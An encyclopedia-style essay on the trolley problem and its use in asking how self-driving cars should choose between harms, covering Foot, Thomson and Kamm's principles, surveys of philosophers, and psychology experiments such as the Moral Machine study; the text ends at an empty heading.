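# The trolley problem as a test case for machine decisions

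## The dilemmas and the question about machines

The trolley problem is a set of thought experiments in moral philosophy about when it is right to kill one person, or let one die, so that several others live. The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the first of them in 1967, and the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the problem in 1976. Psychologists have since used the cases to study moral judgement. In the 2010s, engineers and survey researchers also began using them to ask how a self-driving car should behave when every option hurts somebody. This use raises a new question about whether people hold machines to standards that they do not apply to each other.

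### The switch case and the footbridge case

In the switch case, a trolley with no working brakes is heading for five people who cannot get off the track in time. A bystander can throw a switch to turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. If she does nothing, the five die. Most people say that she may throw the switch.

In the footbridge case, there is no side track. The bystander is on a bridge over the line, next to a very heavy man, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him into its path. Most people say that she may not push him. The pair of verdicts is puzzling because both cases involve a choice between one death and five. Researchers use the term "sacrificial dilemma" for any case in which harming one person would save several others.

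Both cases differ somewhat from the original, which comes from Foot's (1967) *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. Foot was examining a doctrine, which Catholics invoke in arguments about abortion, that distinguishes the harm a person intends from the harm she merely foresees. To test it, Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track with five workmen on it to a track with one. She compared him with a judge who faces a mob holding five hostages and can save them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot expected her readers to say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, and most of them to be appalled at the idea of the judge framing the innocent man.

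Thomson's changes came in two steps, which Lillehammer, in the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*, traces. In 1976 she replaced the driver with a passenger. Foot's driver is already driving at five people, so he kills somebody whichever way he steers, whereas a passenger who leaves the controls alone kills nobody and only lets five people die. The footbridge case first appeared in the same article. Then Thomson (1985), in an article called *The Trolley Problem*, turned the passenger into a bystander, who has even less to do with the trolley. Thomson thought that the bystander may turn it. Of the footbridge she wrote that everybody she had asked said no. (She later changed her mind about the bystander, and came to deny that he may turn the trolley.)

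*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, provides stronger evidence than asking around. It questioned 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, nearly all of whom answered both trolley questions. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 63% accepted or leaned towards switching and 13% towards not switching. For the footbridge, 22% favoured pushing and 56% favoured not pushing. So at least roughly four in ten philosophers would turn the trolley but would not endorse pushing the man. Each of the usual verdicts has a majority, though a smaller one than Thomson's "everybody" suggests. The wording may explain part of the gap, since Thomson asked what the bystander *may* do and the survey asked what one *ought* to do. Many people think that turning the trolley is allowed but not required.

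### Outcomes and duties

A consequentialist judgement depends on outcomes, which in these cases usually means the number of deaths. Utilitarianism is the best-known theory of this kind. A deontological judgement depends on duties or rights, such as a duty not to kill, even when breaking the duty would save more lives. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) illustrates the contrast with the switch case, where a consequentialist would typically divert the trolley because more people would live, while a deontologist may refuse because intentionally causing an innocent person's death is wrong, whatever good comes of it.

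The two views differ more in the footbridge case. Someone who counts only deaths has no reason to treat the bridge differently from the switch, and ought to push the man. Refusing to push him requires a reason other than the number of deaths, such as his right not to be shoved off a bridge.

Throwing the switch is less revealing. Thomson defended it in 1985 and she was not counting deaths only; her defence appeals to rights throughout. A person who diverts the trolley has reached a verdict that a consequentialist would share, but that doesn't mean she reasoned like one. (Philosophers have proposed several principles that would allow diverting and forbid pushing.)

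### From trolleys to vehicles

Engineers came to the same two ways of thinking by considering how to program machines. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, describes two obvious ways to tell a machine directly what to do. Programmers can give it rules to obey (deontology) or a quantity to maximise (consequentialism). Both appeal to engineers because computers are good at following rules and maximising quantities.

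Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, wrote about automated vehicles, which drive themselves without a human ready to take over, at least in some places or conditions. He argues that even very good sensors would not remove the problem, because some collisions are unavoidable. For example, an automated vehicle waiting at a red light with other cars on every side cannot avoid being hit by a distracted truck driver coming up behind it, however well it works.

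On this account, automation changes when the decision is made. A human driver decides how to crash in the moment, under stress and with almost no time. An automated vehicle also senses its surroundings in the moment, but it acts on logic that programmers wrote months or years earlier. Goodall's example (adapted from an earlier writer) is a two-lane bridge on which an oncoming bus suddenly drifts into the vehicle's lane. The vehicle can go off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving nobody else. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash for both. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a crash if the bus corrects its course. The bus more likely won't, and the result is then a severe two-vehicle crash.

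A simple program would give each path a score and take the path with the lowest:

$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the set of possible outcomes of one path, $P(x \mid X)$ is the probability of outcome $x$ if the vehicle takes that path, and $s(x)$ is how bad that outcome is. Goodall considers the probabilities harder to determine technically and $s$ harder to determine morally, since somebody has to put death, injury and property damage on one scale.

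The vehicle's choice depends heavily on $s$. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a severe crash scores 10 and the bus has a 10% chance of correcting its course, so squeezing past scores 9. The vehicle hits the bus if the programmers, long before the encounter, scored the moderate head-on crash at 8, but it tries to squeeze past if they scored it at 9.5.

The best-known case written for this situation is the tunnel problem, which the philosopher Jason Millar described in *An ethical dilemma* (2014), an article on the robotics site Robohub. You are riding in an automated vehicle on a single-lane mountain road, about to enter a narrow tunnel. A child runs into the road and trips, landing in front of the entrance. The vehicle can hit the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel, killing you.

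Millar asks how the vehicle should react and who should decide. He argues against leaving the decision to designers, because they would be treating the dilemma as though it had one right answer for all similar situations, and he thinks it has none. He compares the choice to an end-of-life decision in a hospital, where doctors do not normally impose a treatment on a patient who refuses it. By analogy, he thinks the person in the vehicle should be able to state a preference in advance, at least where the stakes are serious enough to justify asking. A very old passenger might always choose to save the child, and somebody else might choose the opposite. Millar would count both choices as reasonable.

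*The Tunnel Problem*, a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's practical ethics blog, argues that the passenger may not have time to take the wheel. So under Millar's proposal, the passenger decides what the vehicle will do instead of the manufacturer, but still has to decide before the child appears.

The 2014 discussions mostly leave out the possibility that a vehicle's response is settled beforehand without anyone knowing what it will be. If engineers train a system on examples of driving, there may be no line of code about tunnels or children. Their choices of data and training still fix how the vehicle behaves, but they could be as surprised as anyone by what it does on the mountain road.

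### What "ambiguity" might mean

The claim that people tolerate ambiguity in human choices but reject it in a machine's has some immediate plausibility. Most of us would probably accept "I don't know, it happened too fast" from a driver, but not from a company explaining its cars. Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem* makes a similar point when it says that a decision programmed into a machine is precisely how the machine will behave "come what may". It also reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls this a practical question of engineering.

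But "ambiguity" covers at least four different things, and they don't always occur together.

People disagree about these dilemmas, as the philosophers' survey and a Robohub poll on the tunnel problem both show. According to Robohub's *My autonomous car, my safety*, 64% of respondents would have the vehicle carry on and kill the child, and 36% would have it swerve. The respondents were readers who chose to take part, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the public at large thinks. Almost half of them called the choice easy, which suggests that a group can be badly split even when many of its members feel no doubt.

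People also contradict themselves. Chen and Xie gave 1,002 American adults a case similar to the switch case, in which a runaway mine train will kill four miners unless someone diverts it towards one. Some participants judged a human repairman, and others judged a robot or the engineers who programmed it. Across all the versions, 333 people said that diverting the train was impermissible, and 89 of those also said that it should be done. Those two answers seem contradictory, though a few of the 89 may have meant something coherent, such as that diverting breaks a rule one ought to break in an emergency. Another 43 said that diverting was permissible but should not be done, which is consistent, since one can be free to do something and still have better reason not to. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of how people would allocate donated kidneys,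 also found inconsistency in participants' moral judgements and treats it as a problem for any AI model built on those judgements. It also raises the possibility that people's preferences shift as they learn, in which case some apparent contradictions are changes of mind.

Some people are confident of their verdict but cannot state the principle behind it. Foot started from this problem, writing that we have strong intuitions about certain cases but that it is not easy to see the principles involved. After a good deal of work on the same problem, Thomson proposed that one may redirect an existing threat from more people to fewer. She admitted that she did not find it clear why there should be such an exemption, but she still thought it very plausible that there was one.

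Finally, some people have no answer. Foot conceded that in many cases we find it "very hard to know what to say", as Lillehammer notes. In the philosophers' survey, about a quarter of respondents chose "other" for the switch case, and nearly as many did for the footbridge. Those figures overstate how many had no answer, because "other" also includes people with a definite view that the two options don't capture. Having no answer also differs from Millar's position that no single answer is correct for everyone.

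These distinctions matter a lot once a machine is involved. Disagreement takes more than one party, so a single vehicle cannot have it, but two manufacturers could easily sell vehicles that behave differently in the tunnel case. A trained system can give inconsistent verdicts across cases, or consistent verdicts that nobody can reduce to a principle. Having no answer is harder to apply to a machine, because the vehicle will hit either the child or the wall, and people will read whichever it does as its maker's answer. A driver with no answer also hits one or the other, but nobody takes that as a statement of how drivers in general should behave.

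### Four ways to treat a machine differently

The other half of the claim is that people "reject" in machines what they tolerate in humans. This could refer to any of four differences, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

A *difference in expected choice* means that people want a machine to choose differently from a human in the same situation. Someone might think that a father driving his own car is allowed to save himself at the tunnel, but that an automated vehicle carrying the same man should swerve. She could think this without being angrier at the vehicle than at the father for not swerving, and without having an opinion about how safe such vehicles should be overall.

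A *difference in blame* means that people judge the same choice more harshly, or more mildly, when a machine makes it. Chen and Xie review earlier experiments on dilemmas like the switch case, where the death is a side effect. They report that people tended to want the same action from humans and robots but blamed them differently, because participants made sympathetic allowances for the human and not for the robot. Blame can also differ without a dilemma. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* describes experiments in which people were less forgiving of machines after accidents, especially when somebody got hurt.

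A *difference in required safety* concerns the number of accidents rather than the choice between victims. People accept fewer accidents from a machine than from human drivers. A voter might, for example, want to ban automated vehicles unless they killed a tenth as many people per mile as human drivers do. He could hold that view without having thought about whom the vehicle should hit in the crashes that remain, and he could assign blame for each of those crashes exactly as he would if a human had been driving.

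A *difference in required consistency* means that people expect a machine to follow a settled, stated rule where they let a human decide case by case. A regulator might accept either "always brake and stay in lane" or "always take the path with the fewest expected deaths", so long as the manufacturer publishes the rule and the vehicles follow it. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a study of moral consistency in language models, similarly separates the question of whether an agent applies its adopted moral framework coherently from the question of which framework it should adopt. Consistency matters partly because of scale. In The Conversation's *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*, Himmelreich writes that "Algorithms become policy", meaning that if all cars drive themselves, engineers' decisions determine how all cars drive.

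Required consistency is the difference closest to the original claim about ambiguity, and the others are easily mistaken for it. If people in an experiment blame a robot more than a repairman for the same act, or ask for safer cars in a poll, that does not show that they want the machine to follow a rule. A study would have to vary consistency itself to show this, for instance by describing a human and a machine that each decide two matching cases in opposite ways and asking people how much they mind.

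## Whether one principle fits the usual verdicts

The usual verdicts on the switch and the footbridge are consistent only if the two cases differ in some respect that matters. People can follow a principle without being able to state it, and the philosopher Frances Kamm (2013) suggests in *Who Turned the Trolley?* that trolley verdicts may work this way. But a programmer who wants a vehicle to reach the same verdicts by rule has to write the principle down.

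It is hard to find a principle that fits both verdicts, isn't arbitrary, and still gives acceptable answers when the story changes. "Never push anyone off a bridge" fits both verdicts, for example, but it is arbitrary. Philosophers test each proposal by inventing new cases, and every proposal below gives a questionable answer in at least one of them.

### Counting deaths

The simplest principle is to do whatever leads to the fewest deaths, and applying it only requires counting deaths. If the six people knew they would be on the tracks but not which track, each would want the bystander to throw the switch, because that cuts her chance of dying from five in six to one in six.

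Someone who finds the principle attractive enough might even accept that it requires the push. Its verdict is harder to accept in the transplant case, which Thomson developed from a suggestion of Foot's. A surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs. Two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for a check-up, but he refuses when the surgeon asks for his organs. If she operates anyway, one person dies and five live, the same numbers as at the switch.

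Thomson reports that everybody she asked said the surgeon may not operate. Consequentialists often answer that such operations would frighten people away from hospitals. But most people think the operation is no better even if nobody will ever find out.

### Duties not to harm and duties to help

Foot thought that we should decide by the number of people affected only when the duties on both sides are the same kind. Negative duties are duties not to harm people, for instance by killing or robbing them, and positive duties are duties to help them. Negative duties are generally stricter. For example, we may not commit murder to get food for our starving children, even though feeding them is about as strong a positive duty as anyone has.

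This principle handles many cases. The driver of the runaway tram has negative duties to the people on both tracks, so he should do the least injury he can. The surgeon and the judge who could frame an innocent man would both have to break a negative duty to fulfil a positive one. Foot also imagines a doctor with a single dose of a scarce drug that could save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. Only positive duties are at stake, and Foot thinks the doctor should save the five.

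Foot's account also lets us resist blackmail. If a tyrant threatens to torture five people unless we torture one, someone who only counts victims has to comply. On her account we can refuse, because the duty not to torture is stricter than the duty to stop others from torturing.

(Even the scarce drug is open to dispute. In a note printed directly after Foot's essay, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe asked whom the doctor would wrong by giving the whole dose to the one patient. None of the five could say that the doctor owed it to them. Anscombe agreed that "they are more" is a good reason to save the five, but denied that a doctor who ignores it acts badly.)

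The switch case causes more trouble because the bystander, unlike Foot's driver, would break a negative duty only by turning the trolley. She would be harming one person to help others, just as the surgeon would. Foot's distinction therefore seems to forbid turning the trolley, but Thomson was confident in 1985 that anyone may deflect a trolley, a boulder or an avalanche from five people towards one. Foot never claimed that harming one person to help others is always wrong, so she could allow an exception, but she would have to explain why it covers the bystander and not the surgeon.

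Kamm objects that the account also permits too much. Suppose the driver can stop the trolley only by pressing a button that topples a heavy man off a bridge into its path. If the driver doesn't press it, he will kill five people. He therefore has negative duties to both the five and the man, and on this account he ought to kill the man. Yet toppling the man seems as wrong for the driver as it would for a bystander.

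### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The doctrine of double effect, which Foot was arguing against, treats the driver and the bystander alike. A person intends her goal and the means she chooses to reach it, but only foresees the side effects. The doctrine sometimes permits her to cause, as a side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to intend. The bystander at the switch foresees the workman's death but doesn't need it to save the others. The surgeon needs the young man's organs, and the person on the bridge needs the heavy man's body to stop the trolley.

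Foot gives one of the best illustrations of the difference. If the man on the side track found a foothold in the tunnel wall and survived, the driver would not climb down and kill him with a crowbar. But the judge needs his victim dead, so if hanging does not kill the man, the judge has to find another way. Foot once found the arguments for the doctrine conclusive.

A defender of pushing could reply that the pusher needs only the man's weight and would be delighted if he survived. Foot discusses a similar excuse in a story about cave explorers who use dynamite on a fat man stuck in the exit and say they wanted only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. She thinks supporters of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse, but would find it very hard to say how close a harm must be to the intended means before it counts as intended.

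Two other cases are stronger objections to the doctrine of double effect. In the first, from Philippa Foot, a hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but doing so will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. His death would be purely a side effect, so the doctrine gives no reason to treat making the gas differently from flipping the switch. Most people would still say that the hospital may not make the gas.

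In Thomson's loop case, the side track curves round and rejoins the main line. A trolley sent along it would hit the five from the other side if the workman on the side track were not large enough to stop it. On Thomson's test, a person uses someone to save the five only if she could not have saved them had he vanished just before she acted. Without the workman, turning the trolley would still save the five in the ordinary switch case, but not in the loop case. If pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong because it uses him, then turning the trolley in the loop should be wrong too. But Thomson thought it was permissible, because an extra bit of track could not make a major moral difference.

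The loop case is the weaker of these two objections, and the gas case is much harder to explain away. Thomson admits that some people feel more uneasy about the loop than about the ordinary switch. A supporter of double effect can reply that their unease is justified, because the extra track changes what saves the five, and that difference matters under the doctrine.

Kamm also objects to the role of intention itself. A driver might turn the trolley away from five people only because he wants to kill his enemy on the other track. His motive is terrible, but turning the trolley still seems permissible.

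### Redirecting a threat

Thomson proposed in 1985 that the bystander may act if she saves the five by making what already threatens them threaten one person instead, and if her means do not themselves infringe any of that person's serious rights.

The first condition exists because rights normally outweigh totals, so saving five lives is not enough to justify killing someone. But a person who redirects a trolley also adds no new danger to the world, since the trolley was going to kill somebody whatever she did. The surgeon fails this condition because organ failure threatens his patients and he does not transfer it to the young man. The hospital also fails because the fumes are a new threat.

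On the footbridge, the man who pushes does make the trolley threaten one person instead of five, but he fails the second condition, because toppling someone off a bridge infringes that person's rights even if it does him no harm. Thomson considers the objection that if the heavy man is leaning on the handrail, you could make him fall by wobbling it, and that wobbling a handrail infringes nobody's rights. She answers that the means include everything you have to bring about for the trolley to threaten him, including his fall. At the switch, the means include only getting the trolley onto the other track.

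The condition has to concern only serious rights. If the bystander must walk across the workman's land to reach the switch, or borrow his nail file to work it, most people Thomson consulted would let her. The principle therefore depends on how serious a right is, and people disagree about that. In one variant, a mayor has invited hospital patients to picnic on a disused track and promised that no trolley will ever use it. Later he is at the switch, with one patient on that track and five workmen on the other. Thomson thought he plainly may not turn the trolley, and was greatly surprised to meet people who disagreed.

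The table compares these principles on four cases. A bystander makes the choice in every case except the transplant. The "usual" verdict on the loop case is Thomson's and is less secure than the others.

| Case and usual verdict | Fewest deaths | Foot's duties | Double effect | Thomson's redirected threat (1985) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch: may turn the trolley | Keeps | **Gives up** | Keeps | Keeps |
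| Footbridge: may not push | **Gives up** | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Transplant: may not operate | **Gives up** | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Loop: may turn the trolley | Keeps | **Gives up** | **Gives up** | Keeps |

Thomson's principle fits all four verdicts, but this is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because she wrote it with these cases in mind and some principle can always be found to fit four cases. A case she hadn't considered would be a better test.

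### Kamm's refinements

Kamm supplied a counterexample. A trolley is heading for five people who are sitting on a giant turntable, or lazy Susan. A bystander can't redirect the trolley, but she can spin the turntable to move the five out of its way. In Selim Berker's version, from *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), the turntable will then ram into another person and kill him. Kamm judges that the bystander may spin it. Thomson's first condition forbids this, because the turntable that kills the man was threatening nobody before she spun it.

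Kamm's own proposal depends on a distinction between causing people to be safe and doing something that already amounts to their being safe. When the trolley moves away from the five and nothing else threatens them, their safety consists in the trolley's being elsewhere and isn't a further effect of its moving away. The same is true of moving the five away from the trolley. By contrast, when a bomb stops the trolley and a fragment kills a passer-by, the explosion is a separate event that causes the five to be safe, which makes it what Kamm calls a mere means.

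Under Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm, roughly, we may harm some people to save a greater number when the harm results from the greater number being safe, or from something that amounts to their being safe. We may not do so when the harm is a mere means to saving them or comes directly from such a means. This permits the switch and the turntable and forbids the bomb, the gas, the transplant and the push. Kamm suggests a deeper reason for the distinction, which is that in the permissible cases the one person takes the place of the five as the victim, while in the others we subordinate him to them, either by using him or by treating his death as less important than our use of some device.

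The principle can also permit turning the trolley in the loop case. The turn frees the five from every danger they faced before anyone intervened. It also creates a new danger, that the trolley will come back around and hit them, and the workman's body only stops the trolley from undoing the rescue in this way.

Kamm finds cases that are problems for her principle too. Suppose a tractor is also bearing down on the five. If the bystander turns the trolley, it will kill one person on the side track and also press a switch that stops the tractor. This seems permissible, but the principle as stated doesn't permit it, because moving the trolley away doesn't amount to the five being safe while the tractor is still coming. The principle also permits too much. Suppose a trolley is heading for eight people, and a bystander can turn it either towards one person or towards a machine of his own that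 is keeping five others alive. Kamm thinks he should let it disconnect the machine, although five people then die instead of one, because he never owed them that help. A principle based only on the sizes of the harms and how they come about leaves this out.

The principle has become hard to apply. A programmer could write a rule against hitting one person as a means of stopping the vehicle from hitting others, but it is less clear how she would write one that distinguishes causing safety from constituting it. Kamm also presents the principle as a rough description that still needs modifying.

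### Thomson's change of mind

All of these attempts assume that the bystander may turn the trolley. In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson argued that this assumption is wrong. If the bystander may not turn it, the switch and footbridge cases get the same verdict, and Foot's distinction between killing and letting die is enough to explain both.

In *Thomson's Trolley Switch* (2011), Robert Shaver sets out Thomson's argument and disputes it. Thomson begins by giving the bystander a third option. He can do nothing, turn the trolley to the right and kill one workman, or turn it to the left and kill himself. She holds that someone who wants to do a good deed, and can make the necessary sacrifice himself, may not force it on somebody else. So the bystander may not turn the trolley to the right. Morality doesn't require him to give up his life, so he may decline to turn it to the left. If he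 declines, he has to let the five die.

Without the option on the left, this is the ordinary switch case. Most of us would not have killed ourselves to save the five, so Thomson concludes that we could not "decently" regard ourselves as entitled to sacrifice the workman. A few heroes would have killed themselves, but they may not turn the trolley either, because the workman hasn't agreed to sacrifice himself and doesn't have to.

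Thomson still thinks that the driver may turn the trolley, and that he must. In a passage that Kamm quotes, she compares him to a motorist whose brakes fail with five people on the road ahead. If he takes his hands off the wheel and runs them down, he can't plausibly say that he merely let them die. An automated vehicle heading for five pedestrians looks more like this motorist than like a bystander, so her reversal wouldn't rule out swerving towards one person. Thomson also thinks that the motorist ought to steer so as to kill only himself, if he can. This is harder to apply to an automated vehicle, because the person who would die in it is a passenger, who isn't driving at anybody.

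Shaver replies that a person can lack the standing to do something that is nevertheless permissible. Suppose you would refuse to suffer a blackened toenail to save five lives. You could hardly feel entitled to blacken somebody else's toenail to save them, yet you ought to do it, because five lives matter more. Similarly, a president who dodged the draft when young may be in no position to conscript others, but whether he should introduce a draft still depends on the reasons for and against it. Refusing to turn the trolley on yourself may reflect badly on your character, but the five lives are still a reason to turn it on someone else.

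One could object that people may refuse to die to save five others, but may not refuse to lose a toenail. Kamm avoids this objection with an example in which the person harmed is killed. She thinks you may put a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it and kill someone else, even though you would not have done so if the trolley were going to bounce towards you. The other person has not consented to being killed and has no duty to consent.

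These replies seem to me too strong for the argument from what the bystander would have paid.

The appeal to consent is stronger if Thomson adds that killing without consent is worse than letting die without consent. But then it relies on the old distinction between killing and letting die, which the switch case originally gave reason to doubt. Kamm's driver with the button also remains a problem, because if the prospect of killing five were enough to permit killing one, the driver would be allowed to topple the heavy man.

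### Whether the footbridge verdict deserves trust

Thomson gave up the usual verdict on the switch. The psychologist Joshua Greene and the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer would give up the one on the footbridge. Greene's brain-imaging experiments led him to think that emotional responses drive the refusal to push, and he and Singer argue that these responses are a poor guide to right and wrong. Berker reconstructs their main argument in four steps:

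1. The emotional response behind deontological verdicts depends on whether a harm is "up close and personal".
2. Whether a harm is up close and personal doesn't matter morally.
3. So the response depends on something that doesn't matter morally.
4. So deontological verdicts carry no weight, while consequentialist ones keep theirs.

Singer makes the second step look plausible. For most of human history, people could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so we may well have evolved a strong reaction to that kind of violence and a much weaker one to throwing switches. Singer asks why it should matter whether a killing uses a method that existed a million years ago or one that is only two hundred years old. If it doesn't matter, a designer has no reason to build our squeamishness into a machine, and one of the main counterexamples to counting deaths fails.

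Berker first replies that closeness doesn't match the verdicts. Ramming a turntable into someone is about as personal as pushing him, yet Kamm approves of it. Opening a trapdoor under the heavy man from a distance is impersonal, but Kamm thinks toppling him by machine is as wrong as doing it by hand. Greene's team had used a more careful definition, on which a harm is personal if it is serious, falls on particular people and does not come from deflecting an existing threat. The turntable is a counterexample to that too, and Greene has conceded that the definition fails.

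The right feature may not look irrelevant once someone has identified it. The difference between redirecting a danger and creating one, for example, is much harder to dismiss than the difference between near and far. Berker also points out that a deontologist can reverse the argument and say that consequentialist verdicts ignore something that matters, such as the fact that the five and the one are separate people with separate lives.

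Berker's most general objection is that the brain scans contribute nothing to the argument, which is just as convincing without the word "emotional". Its conclusion depends on the second step, which Greene and Singer both accept is a moral judgement. Greene replied in *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker* (2010), which he called a work in progress, and returned to the subject in a 2014 article.

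Berker is persuasive about the brain scans, but other evidence about moral judgement can still be relevant. The argument's first step is a claim about what people respond to, which experiments can test. If people refused to push a man in a red coat but agreed to push a man in a blue one, we could distrust their verdicts without a theory of ethics. Nothing in the argument so far shows that the footbridge verdict depends on a similarly irrelevant detail.

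### What the cases can settle

Kamm compares trolley cases to scientific experiments. They are artificial because philosophers design them so that rival principles imply different verdicts, and looking for a third option that saves everyone would defeat that purpose. Testing principles against the cases shows that the usual verdicts are consistent, since double effect and Thomson's 1985 principle each permit the switch and forbid the push. This doesn't show that ordinary people follow either principle, because many others would fit the same two verdicts.

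The cases can also reveal unwelcome implications of a principle, including some that its supporters might not have noticed. Kamm describes a driver who can let the trolley kill five people, turn it onto a bridge where it will knock two people to their deaths, or press a switch that drops one man in front of it. On her approach, he may be permitted to kill the two but forbidden to kill the one. Anyone who adopts her approach has to be willing to defend a choice that kills one more person than the alternative.

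Trolley cases can't settle whether to give up a principle or a verdict that conflicts with it. Thomson came to trust the distinction between killing and letting die more than her verdict that the bystander may turn the trolley, and she gave up the verdict. Shaver is more confident in that verdict than in any principle that forbids turning the trolley. They disagree about how much weight an intuition should carry against a theory, and another trolley case is unlikely to resolve that.

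A programmer could run Thomson's test for using a person in a simulation, by removing the person and checking whether the planned manoeuvre still saves the others. A vehicle programmed to reject every manoeuvre that fails this test would never use one pedestrian's body to shield five. It would also not turn in the loop case, and its programmer would have to decide whether that was a fault.

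## Experiments on how people judge and how stable their judgements are

Psychologists usually study what people respond to in trolley cases by giving volunteers a short written case, called a vignette, and asking whether the person in it should act, or how bad acting would be. If changing one detail shifts the answers, that detail affects people's judgements, whether or not they would defend its influence. Answers are unstable if they shift when volunteers judge the same vignette again a week later.

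### The ranking of the classic cases

The largest set of answers comes from *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020). Their Moral Machine website mainly asks about self-driving cars but also had a "Classic" mode, which presented the switch, loop and footbridge cases in random order. About 70,000 people answered all three. On average across the countries, 81% would sacrifice the one person in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. In every country, support for the sacrifice was highest in the switch case and lowest in the footbridge case.

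The loop result partly supports both sides of the dispute about double effect. Most people agree with Thomson and would turn the trolley, but somewhat fewer would turn it than in the plain switch case, as a supporter of double effect would predict.

The footbridge result fits the idea of a "usual verdict" less well, because about half of these people would push the man, more than twice the share among the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey. The sample may explain some of the gap. People chose to visit the website, and of the roughly 20,000 who completed a questionnaire about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that acceptance of sacrifice in footbridge-type cases has risen over the decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. The ranking of the three cases therefore has much better support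 than any of the percentages.

The percentages also vary a lot between countries. Americans are much more willing to sacrifice the one person than people in China or Japan are. But that comparison exaggerates the difference between East and West, because Americans are among the most willing in the West, while Chinese and Japanese respondents are among the least willing in the East.

Awad and colleagues found that people are more willing to sacrifice one person for several in societies with higher "relational mobility", meaning how easily people can make new friends and leave old ones. Across the 23 countries with data, the correlation was 0.67 for the switch case and 0.64 for the footbridge case. The researchers suggest that people distrust someone who endorses such a sacrifice, and that losing a friend's trust is worse where friends are hard to replace. This is still a conjecture, since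 the studies of distrust that they cite all come from Western countries.

They also suggest that a universal ranking reflects basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* accepts the ranking but objects that they give no evidence for this explanation. The objection seems right, because a norm against pushing people off bridges could also be universal. More varied samples would help, and *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of sacrifice among a horticultural population in Nicaragua.

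### Hands and levers

In the footbridge case, the man's death is a means of saving the others, and the bystander also pushes him by hand. Comparing this case only with the switch case can't show which of these two features people object to.

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects to rate actions from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Everyone rated a switch case. Half also rated pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of a runaway boxcar, and the other half rated dropping someone in front of it by pulling a lever that opens a trapdoor.

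| Action | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Diverting the boxcar with a switch | 3.7 |
| Dropping someone through a trapdoor | 4.5 |
| Pushing someone by hand | 5.3 |

Replacing the push with a trapdoor opened by a lever halved the difference between people's ratings of pushing and switching. This gives some support to Greene and Singer's claim that people react to up-close harm. But people still rated the trapdoor on the bad side of the midpoint and the switch on the good side, so they condemned the act even without physical contact.

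In 2009, Greene and colleagues compared several modified versions of the classic cases. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, people found harm least acceptable when the agent both intended it and used personal force. Bago and colleagues repeated those experiments in 45 countries in 2022. Personal force affected people's judgements in every cultural group. Combining force with intention had a clear extra effect in Western countries, but the evidence elsewhere was inconclusive.

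People often can't identify what influenced their judgements. In 2006, Cushman, Young and Hauser gave people pairs of cases that differed in one respect, such as whether the harm was a means or a side effect, and asked them to justify judging the two differently. Most could cite the difference between acting and failing to act, but only a minority could cite the difference between a means and a side effect, even though it had influenced their judgements. This supports Kamm's suggestion that people follow principles they can't state. It also means that a programmer can't discover those principles just by asking people.

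### The dual-process account

Greene's explanation of the pattern is called the dual-process account. In 2001 he and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged a series of dilemmas. Brain regions that neuroscientists associate with emotion were more active during cases like the footbridge than during cases like the switch.

According to the dual-process account, a fast emotional reaction against harming someone competes with slower, deliberate reasoning about harms and benefits. Throwing a switch provokes only a weak emotional reaction, so most people count lives and approve. People approve of pushing a man only if they override the stronger reaction it provokes.

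The account predicts that people who approve of pushing should take longer to answer than people who refuse. The 2001 study seemed to confirm this. But Berker pointed out that the comparison pooled very different dilemmas, including some where the killing was so plainly unjustified that nearly everyone rejected it quickly. Those cases could lower the average time for refusals even if people were no quicker to refuse than to approve in the hard cases.

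*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* objects more broadly that the account has never been specified as a computational model. Researchers can therefore derive only weak predictions from it, and these often depend on their own sense of when the emotional process should start. The article calls the evidence for those predictions "contradictory, tenuous, and/or equivocal".

It also objects to how researchers normally label the answers, with "do something" as utilitarian and "do nothing" as deontological. In the usual cases, saving the most lives always requires action and respecting the duty not to kill always requires inaction. A person may therefore refuse to push out of concern for the man's rights or simply because they dislike intervening, and may agree out of concern for the five or because they don't much mind killing.

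Data from Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) suggest that it is risky to infer from a consequentialist judgement that the person who made it was moved by the greater good. Among 208 Belgian students, a preference for consequentialist answers correlated with enjoying effortful thought (0.23), as one would expect from the dual-process account. But it correlated about equally with psychopathic traits (0.24), and slightly negatively with concern for other people (−0.14). These correlations are all small.

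One remedy is the CNI (consequences, norms, inaction) model. Researchers add versions of a dilemma in which a duty requires action, or in which acting does more harm than good. They can then estimate how much a person responds to outcomes, how much to duties, and how much she prefers to do nothing regardless of either.

### The order of the cases

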